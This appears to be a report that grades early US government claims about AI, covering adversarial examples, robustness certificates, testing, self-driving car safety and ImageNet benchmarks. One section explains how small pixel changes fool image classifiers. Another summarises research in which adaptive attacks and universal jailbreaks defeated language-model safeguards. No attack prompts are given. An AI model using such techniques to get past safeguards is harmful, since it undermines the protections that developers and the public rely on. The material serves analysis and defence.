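- x is the original picture, as a list of colour values, and x′ is the altered one.
- J is the error function used in training, which is low when the network gives the correct label, "panda".
- ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes of J, one for each colour value. Each slope shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the error.
- sign keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1.
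- ε is the size of the change. Here it was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record.

Training uses slopes to change the parameters so that the error falls. The attack instead changes the picture, with the parameters fixed, so that the error rises. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

The formula behind the added pattern only pushes the picture away from "panda", and the network happened to label the result "gibbon". JASON was therefore not quite right to describe the pattern as the most direct route from panda to gibbon. Aiming at a particular wrong label requires a different version of the formula, which lowers the error for that label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out this version.

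Such a small change can have a large effect because it applies to so many colour values. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 of them, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. If the values move by the same amount in random directions, the changes mostly cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by only about 0.03 (0.007 × 0.01 × √150,000). A network can therefore be barely affected by ordinary noise and still fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

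This explanation undermines half of JASON's argument. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of the pixels. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although the changes to the images were larger than in the panda example. Such a model has fewer than 800 weights, which would fit on a page or two, so a mass of unreadable parameters can't be what makes a model vulnerable. Having many inputs matters more. The researchers called criticism of deep networks on this point "somewhat misguided" because a deep network, unlike a weighted sum, can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks. They didn't know whether training would find such a function.

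### Training on attacks

The obvious cure is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. In adversarial training, the program looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over examples of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. For each picture, the program first searches for the most damaging change within a set limit, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed picture.

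Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this method on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to ordinary and attacked pictures. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was still fooled, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%, so users could not have relied on low confidence to warn them of errors. Training with random noise of the same size, instead of worst-case changes, barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

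Researchers proposed many other defences, and most of them failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made the slopes hard to calculate without removing the underlying weakness. The three researchers completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a better one.

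### What a certificate guarantees

To escape this cycle, some researchers looked for defences with a mathematical guarantee. The one that worked on large networks was randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee of its kind. The program makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, asks the network to label them all, and gives the most common label as its answer. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter that answer, where

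R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of copies that receive the winning label, and p_B is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90% to 10%, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The guarantee works because when an attacker changes the picture slightly, its noisy copies also change only slightly. The old and new distributions of copies overlap so much that if the network gives a clear majority of the old copies one label, it must give a majority of the new copies the same label. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so nobody has to understand its parameters.

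R measures the total change to the image. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale where 1 is the full range from dark to bright. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test pictures that a program labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated size. The 2025 figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which describes a method that cleans up the noisy copies before the network sees them:

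| Size of change | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

Most of the gain at the smallest size had come by 2022, when *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) reached 71% by combining existing models with no further training. The 2025 test used only 100 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so its 74% may not be a real improvement.

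These guarantees hold, but only for small changes. The panda attack moved about 150,000 colour values by roughly one step out of 255 each, a total change of √150,000 ÷ 255, or about 1.5. A certificate of size 0.5 would not have covered that. At size 1.5, the 2025 method certified 56% of the pictures.

Guaranteeing labels against larger changes requires stronger noise, which makes the picture harder for the network to recognize. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that, on small pictures in ten categories, a network using light noise labelled 87% correctly but could guarantee none against a change of size 1. With noise four times as strong, it could guarantee 19% at that size but labelled only 48% correctly. Choosing the noise separately for each picture reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Certifying one picture took an average of 14 to 23 seconds on a single graphics card,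 far too slow for a vehicle or a missile.

A certificate also shows only that small changes to one picture won't alter the network's answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't cover fog or an unfamiliar camera angle.

### How accurate are the most robust networks?

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but it can be tested against standard attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories:

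| Test | Best ordinary network | Most robust network, normal pictures | Most robust network, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on the small pictures and 4 on ImageNet. The figures in the last column may be too high, because a stronger attack could lower them. The newest robust network in the comparison is from 2024, so progress on the standard leaderboard seems to have slowed.

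Robust networks make more mistakes on normal pictures than ordinary networks do. Some of the gap on ImageNet exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs, but Bunzel found that robust networks were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same design.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial pictures and fitted formulas to the results, as OpenAI had done for language models. They predicted that accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool the networks would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips.

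They then showed attacked pictures to people, who also got only about 90% right. In roughly a tenth of the pictures, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network that disagrees with that label may not be wrong. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score on this test would be meaningless.

### Can anyone verify the network itself?

The Strategic Plan distinguished verification, which establishes that a system meets a formal specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets its users' needs. JASON doubted that deep learning was "immediately amenable" to either.

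An answer for small networks came within weeks, in February 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a method for proving facts about networks. They applied it to an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system's networks each had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The researchers proved that the networks met several requirements for every input in a given range, and found one requirement that a network did not meet.

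A simple way to prove something about infinitely many inputs is to track ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit calculates 2x₁ − x₂ and turns negative results into zero. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes that range to the next layer and repeats the process through the last one. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, this proves that the network labels every input in the starting ranges correctly.

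But the ranges get too wide. If two units both output the same number, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that uses only the ranges puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up over many layers until the program can prove nothing. Exact methods avoid this by keeping track of how the units depend on one another, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had made them work beyond about 100,000 units, and that even networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

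Another obstacle, besides speed, is that nobody can write a formal specification of what a panda looks like, whereas the designers of the aircraft system could write down requirements about distances and angles. Researchers instead prove that a network's answer stays the same for pictures close to a given one, which is much weaker than proving that the answer is correct.

### Attacks on language models

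The problem is harder with language models. A limit on changes to a picture can be stated as the amount each pixel's brightness may change, but the same request can be worded in countless ways, and there is no agreed measure of how much two wordings differ. Bartoldson and colleagues noted that making even small image networks moderately robust took so much computing power that some researchers already doubted anyone could do the same for large language models.

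Companies protect these models mainly by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by adding filters, separate models that check inputs and outputs. The important test is whether these defences withstand an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and adjusts to it. In October 2025 *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested twelve recent defences this way. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Carlini, who had helped to break the image defences in 2018, was one of the researchers.

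Some filters have done better. Early in 2025, Anthropic reported that its new filters had cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. It then invited the public to try to bypass them. After several days, four of 339 participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one had found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for nearly all forbidden questions.

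Even a success rate of 4.4% is high if attackers can keep trying. If 100 attempts each had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps setting off its filters, a protection that a smoothed image classifier doesn't have.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed had risen from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. In February 2026 its researchers described an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's filters. Developing the attack triggered many flags, so they recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many requests as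 well as checking each one. Defences have made attacks slower and more expensive, which can stop many attackers, but they don't come close to proving that no attack will succeed.

### Proving the code instead

Formal verification has made much more progress on programs that AI writes. A programmer, or a model, states exactly what a program must do. The model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, published in September 2025, researchers gave language models thousands of such specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have become much better at formal proof since then, so these figures are probably out of date.

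This verifies only the program, not the network that wrote it. The network might produce ten faulty programs before a correct one, and the checker would reject all ten.

The method works only as well as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes the check. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For many things people want from AI, such as a sound diagnosis or a fair summary, no complete specification exists, so a checker can't prove that the system does them correctly.

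### The case for extensive testing

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave more modest advice at a 2016 White House workshop. He argued that because AI programs were so opaque, the most effective way to reduce the risk of unintended outcomes was to make a long list of bad outcomes and create many specialised tests to rule them out.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a photo-captioning program gives offensive captions to 5% of close-ups of dark-skinned faces, and one photograph in 1,000 is such a close-up. A random test of 10,000 photographs would include about ten of these close-ups, and the program would have a 60% chance of captioning all of them inoffensively. A test using 300 of these close-ups would produce about 15 offensive captions and would almost certainly reveal the fault.

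Testing can't prove that a fault is absent. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 3 million for a rate below one in a million. The White House report held that developers should not deploy a system without "justified confidence" that it is safe. For rare but disastrous failures, meeting that standard can require more tests than anyone can run.

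The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The Strategic Plan warned that AI systems may face more situations than anyone can examine, including some that their designers never considered. The White House report gave the example of a cleaning robot that was trained on factory floors and might be dangerous in an office. An attacker can also search for inputs that the testers missed, so a one-in-a-million failure rate is reassuring only if nobody is deliberately choosing inputs that cause failures.

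Still, Moore was comparing testing with the alternatives, and ten years later nothing has replaced it. Certificates cover only small changes, exact proofs work only for small networks, and researchers who study the inside of networks can't yet predict how a large model will behave in new situations. AI companies and government institutes now run large collections of specialised tests before a model's release, including attempts to break its safeguards. Moore was right that testing was the best protection available, but he overstated what it could do when he used the words "rule out".

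### "Always" and "too often"

JASON's "always" is too strong for spaces with millions of dimensions. A single-unit network can tell whether a picture's average brightness is above one half, and it will be right about every picture, however many pixels there are. Errors are hard to avoid for categories like pandas, which have no exact definition or clear boundary. Nobody has built a network that recognises everyday objects without such pockets of error, and for some pictures people don't agree on the right answer.

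How much these pockets matter to a user depends on how often the system runs into them. A system sorting holiday photographs will rarely hit one, and little is lost when it does, but an enemy will search for them. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison still misidentifies more than a third of ImageNet pictures after changes that are hard to see. JASON's theory went too far, but its practical warning was sound because it was advising the Defense Department.

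| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| In spaces with millions of dimensions, some pockets will always be misclassified (JASON) | Partly held: wrong as a general rule, but still without an exception for everyday objects |
| Such mistakes are probably intolerable in defence systems (JASON) | Held |
| It is not clear that deep learning is immediately open to verification and validation (JASON) | Held, then overtaken for small networks; held for large ones |
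| AI systems can face more situations than anyone can test (Strategic Plan) | Held |
| Extensive, specialised testing is the most effective protection available (Moore, in the White House report) | Held |
| Such tests can rule out the bad outcomes on the list (Moore, in the White House report) | Partly held |

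## Was policy, rather than technology, holding back self-driving cars?

JASON doubted that deep networks could be made reliable enough for defence, but it was much more confident that they could drive. In the executive summary of its January 2017 report, the panel wrote that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that they were "now limited less by technology than by policy". Many of the period's other claims underestimated AI, but here the panel treated the technical problem as already mostly solved.

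About fifty pages later, JASON gave the Defense Department a very different assessment, writing that the performance of self-driving cars was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments" and that military ground vehicles would need at least another decade of difficult work. After roadworks, a car has to tell new lane markings from old ones, and snow may hide both. It also has to handle potholes, careless children and windblown rubbish bins. Engineers could deal with any one of these, but there were a great many such slightly unusual situations. JASON thought driver assistance was more likely than full autonomy for the military, perhaps in convoys where only the first truck has a driver.

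The two passages agree only if the summary was about civilian cars in easy conditions, such as a dry suburb with clear markings. The summary doesn't include that limit, so an official who read only the first page would have been misled. JASON was also careless about the evidence. It credited the cars with "millions of hours" of road experiments, but Google, the leading developer, had driven about two million miles on public roads by October 2016, which is about 100,000 hours at 20 miles an hour.

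### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

The National Science and Technology Council had been more careful three months earlier. In the White House report, it noted that Americans drive about 100 million miles for every road death, and called matching this record "a formidable challenge". Driving has no concise description that a programmer could turn into code. For example, a skilled driver may cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, although traffic laws forbid it.

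The council argued that such situations are rare but that a car has to handle nearly all of them correctly. Suppose a car meets one unusual situation every 10,000 miles, and one in ten of its mistakes in these situations kills someone. It will meet 10,000 of them in 100 million miles. To cause no more than one death over that distance, it can make at most ten mistakes, so it has to handle at least 99.9% of the situations correctly.

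Showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers takes a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen no more than once in a given number of trials, testers need about three times that many trials without a failure. Human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used a slightly higher death rate and calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the lower death rate, a single death raises the requirement from 300 million to about 474 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 630 million.

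Nobody could have known in January 2017 that self-driving technology was good enough, whatever the law allowed. Google's cars had covered less than 1% of the distance needed to show that it was, and they had done so with people ready to take over.

### Missed deadlines and two accidents

Car companies were as optimistic as JASON's summary. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. General Motors planned to open a driverless taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. All three missed their dates. Cruise said it needed more testing, and Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 because profitable driverless cars were still a long way off.

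Arizona's looser rules let Uber test its self-driving cars sooner, but they didn't make the software ready. In December 2016 California stopped Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The employee behind the wheel had been watching a video on a phone.

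In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its parent company, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

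California let Waymo keep its permits, and there was evidence that its cars were safer than Cruise's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies' early driverless miles in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise.

Waymo has since grown quickly. In October 2026, it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and had 4,000 cars, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California alone, it completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

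### Are driverless cars safer than people now?

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
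| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have been in about 404. They did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. The method comes from peer-reviewed research by Waymo staff and others, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

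*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Driverless car companies must report tiny scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes that met the standard was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

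Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers researchers choose for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues used police figures for the whole urban area. But even Waymo's own, broader count of its cars' injury crashes in the city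 gives a rate of 0.67, about half the lower human rate, so its cars have the lower rate in either comparison.

Some of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Robotaxis could also cancel part of the safety benefit if they add traffic. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. The comparison doesn't cover motorways or snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

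The results also apply only to Waymo, the one company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The White House report had warned that a lack of shared crash data would make it harder to establish that a system was safe. Since 2021 companies have had to report their crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every driverless operator that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types.

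Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. Figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a rough check. Human drivers in their study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the council's figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

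Driverless Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025, although in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Even if there have been no more since, drivers who average six fatal crashes over the same distance would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A few hundred million more miles could settle whether Waymo's rate is lower, and its cars now cover about 100 million every six months. But Waymo's figures combine many versions of the software, so a good record doesn't guarantee that the latest version is equally safe.

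### How much did the rules delay driverless cars?

If policy had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have spread quickly wherever the law allowed them. They did not:

| Place | What the rules allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Cars with nobody at the wheel by late 2017 | Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 |
| Texas | Driverless cars from 2017 | The first driverless taxi service opened in late 2022 |
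| California | No tests without a person at the wheel until April 2018; paid driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco from August 2023 | Waymo drove 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024 |
| New York | From 2017, tests only with a person at the wheel and police supervision | No driverless taxi service by the end of 2025 |

Arizona is the clearest case of technology, rather than policy, holding back self-driving cars. Waymo had permission, money and a dry, sunny suburb with wide roads, but it drove only 74,000 driverless miles there in 2020, about as far as five or six average Americans drive in a year. By 2024 it was driving 20.9 million a year, because the cars had improved a great deal under nearly the same law. The pandemic reduced the 2020 figure, but it can't explain why so little had happened in the two years before.

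Regulation did cause some delay. Waymo waited about eight months for California's 2023 decision, although its cars were already good enough to carry more passengers. New York's rules would have kept driverless taxis out even if the technology had been perfect. Federal safety standards were written for cars with steering wheels, and General Motors never got the exemption it requested in 2018 for a car without one. Waymo avoided this problem by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars.

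Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it applies only once the cars are at least slightly safer, and in 2017 no company could show that its cars were.

JASON's summary therefore describes San Francisco in 2023, or New York today, better than it describes the United States when the panel wrote it. The report's seventh chapter was closer to the truth, because Waymo's first driverless cars, in late 2017, did run in a benign environment. The military forecast also looks sound. In 2019 the US Army began trials of convoys much like the ones JASON had described, and it was still commissioning new prototypes in 2023.

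| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles are limited less by technology than by policy (JASON, summary) | Wrong |
| Their performance is only now becoming acceptable in benign environments (JASON, chapter 7) | Held |
| Self-driving military ground vehicles need at least a decade of work (JASON, chapter 7) | Not yet due until January 2027, but likely to hold |
| Matching human drivers' record of one death per 100 million miles is a formidable challenge (White House report) | Held |
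| Automated vehicles will eventually be safer than human drivers (White House report) | Partly held: true for injuries where Waymo operates, not yet shown for deaths |

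## Did benchmarks measure what governments took them to measure?

Most AI systems have no performance record like a self-driving car's crashes per mile, so governments relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The Strategic Plan said that benchmarks "provide objective data to track the evolution of AI science and technologies". It also listed tasks at which AI had surpassed people, and gave 2015 as the year for both image and speech recognition.

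The National Science and Technology Council was more careful in the White House report. It compared the best program's 3.5% error rate on images with 5% for people, but noted that the human figure was "according to one error measure". The cover letter claimed only that machines had surpassed people in "some aspects of image recognition".

### What officials knew was missing

The task force admitted that existing benchmarks each covered a single domain. It wanted test data that represented difficult real problems, "not just simplified versions", and agreement on how to decide which answers were right. Although it had said about twenty pages earlier that AI was ahead of people at six tasks, it listed "comparison to human performance" among the things that still needed standard metrics.

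NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on standards, repeats the phrase "objective data" and the complaint about single domains. NIST considered metrics and performance testing fairly ready for standards, but described safety, risk management, explainability and security as being in their "formative stages". It called the ability to measure an AI system's trustworthiness "limited" and warned that standards written too early may not fit the technology. It also said that work on standards specific to AI "has only recently begun in earnest".

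Officials therefore knew that they couldn't yet measure safety or explainability well. They had fewer doubts about accuracy scores, but those scores turned out to need more careful interpretation than officials gave them.

### Where the 5% came from

The figures for images come from an annual contest to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph had one official label, and a program was marked correct if any of its five guesses matched it. This "top-5" rule can be generous. For example, ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can be marked correct by naming all five, without identifying which kind it is.

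The human figure appears in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who tested two people:

| | Practice pictures | Test pictures | Person's error | Error of the 2014 winning program on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The 5% is the error rate of the first annotator alone, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, whose blog post the task force cited. Measured against the second annotator, programs had surpassed people by 2013. If an answer counts as correct when either person got it right, the human error rate was 2.4% on the 204 pictures that both labelled, and no program had matched that by 2015.

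Many of Karpathy's mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the categories rather than from poor eyesight. About 37% involved fine distinctions, such as those among more than 120 kinds of dog, and in another 24% he had not realised the right category was on the list. He had 13 example pictures of each category, while the programs had trained on about 1,200 of each.

His score also has a margin of error. For an error rate p measured on n pictures, the standard error is

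√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

so the 95% range runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The first program to claim victory, described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), had an error of 4.94%, well inside that range. Its developers at Microsoft wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. The program that won later that year reached 3.57%, which is too large a gap to put down to chance. By then a program really had beaten Karpathy at this test, but the task force turned that into a claim about people and image recognition.

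The number has lasted. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

The claim about speech had the same weakness, since Baidu's system beat people mainly on clearly read speech. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) reports an error rate of 3.6% for the system on one set of newspaper articles read aloud, against 5.0% for people. But *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reports that the system's error rate was 7.9% on American and Canadian accents, against 4.9% for people, and 21.6% on recordings from noisy places, against 11.8% for people.

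In the month the Strategic Plan came out, Microsoft announced that its software had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations, with an error rate of 5.9% for both. IBM then had people transcribe the same recordings more carefully, and the human error rate dropped to 5.1%. Measured human performance depended on who took the test and how hard they tried.

### Rebuilding the test

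A more basic worry was that programs had become good at the ImageNet test rather than at recognising objects, because researchers had spent years adjusting them to score well on the same pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test as much like the old one as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions.

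Every program's accuracy with one guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program dropped from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five. Its 10% error rate with five guesses was about as bad as that of the best programs five years earlier.

If programs had been fitted to the old pictures, the newest ones should have gained the least on the new test. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On average,

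new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a program that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for the drop in accuracy. Recht's team had asked several workers whether each picture matched its label, and tried to pick new pictures with the same level of agreement as the originals. But a few workers give a noisy estimate, so a picture that 60% of people would accept may happen to get eight votes out of ten. Choosing pictures with high measured agreement brings in more overrated pictures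 than underrated ones, so the new pictures were worse examples of their categories than they seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) adds that the new test has more pictures with several correct labels, only one of which counts. A program that answers "keyboard" for a picture of a desk with a keyboard on it may be marked wrong.

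### A fairer contest with people

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) dealt with both problems by accepting every correct label and allowing one guess. Five of the researchers trained for the test with help from a dog show judge and a 400-page guide they had written. Each then labelled 1,000 pictures from the original test and 1,000 from the rebuilt one.

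| | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a network design from 2015 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best program in the study, from 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person on the original test | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people were more accurate than the programs of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Only the newest programs were about as accurate as the best person, and people were still clearly better at identifying objects. The best person identified more than 99% of objects correctly in both tests, while the best program identified 95% in the original test and 89% in the rebuilt one. These people had studied far more than an ordinary person would, so the comparison is with experts.

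On the rebuilt test, people's scores fell by no more than one point, while programs' scores fell by 5 to 8. Ambiguous pictures can't explain that difference, because people coped with them. Part of the drop that Recht's team had found therefore reflected a real weakness in the programs, though a smaller one than it first appeared.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 programs had overtaken the best of the five people overall, but still not on objects. The early 2020s fit the evidence better than 2015 as the date when programs passed trained people on ImageNet.

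### Wrong labels and shortcuts

As programs improved, mistakes in the test itself mattered more. Russakovsky's team had found wrong labels on 5 of the 1,500 pictures in its human test, or 0.3%. A later estimate for ImageNet, based on workers' checks of labels that an algorithm had flagged, was 5.83%. The contest's winning error rate had by then fallen to 2.25%. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent programs had improved much less than their official scores suggested. Some of the apparent progress had come from programs learning the original labelers' habits.

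Wrong labels can also make a program look worse than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of one leading program and decided that 298 were not clear mistakes. In one case the program had called a yellow car a taxi, although nothing but its colour marked it as one. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found that the program was right.

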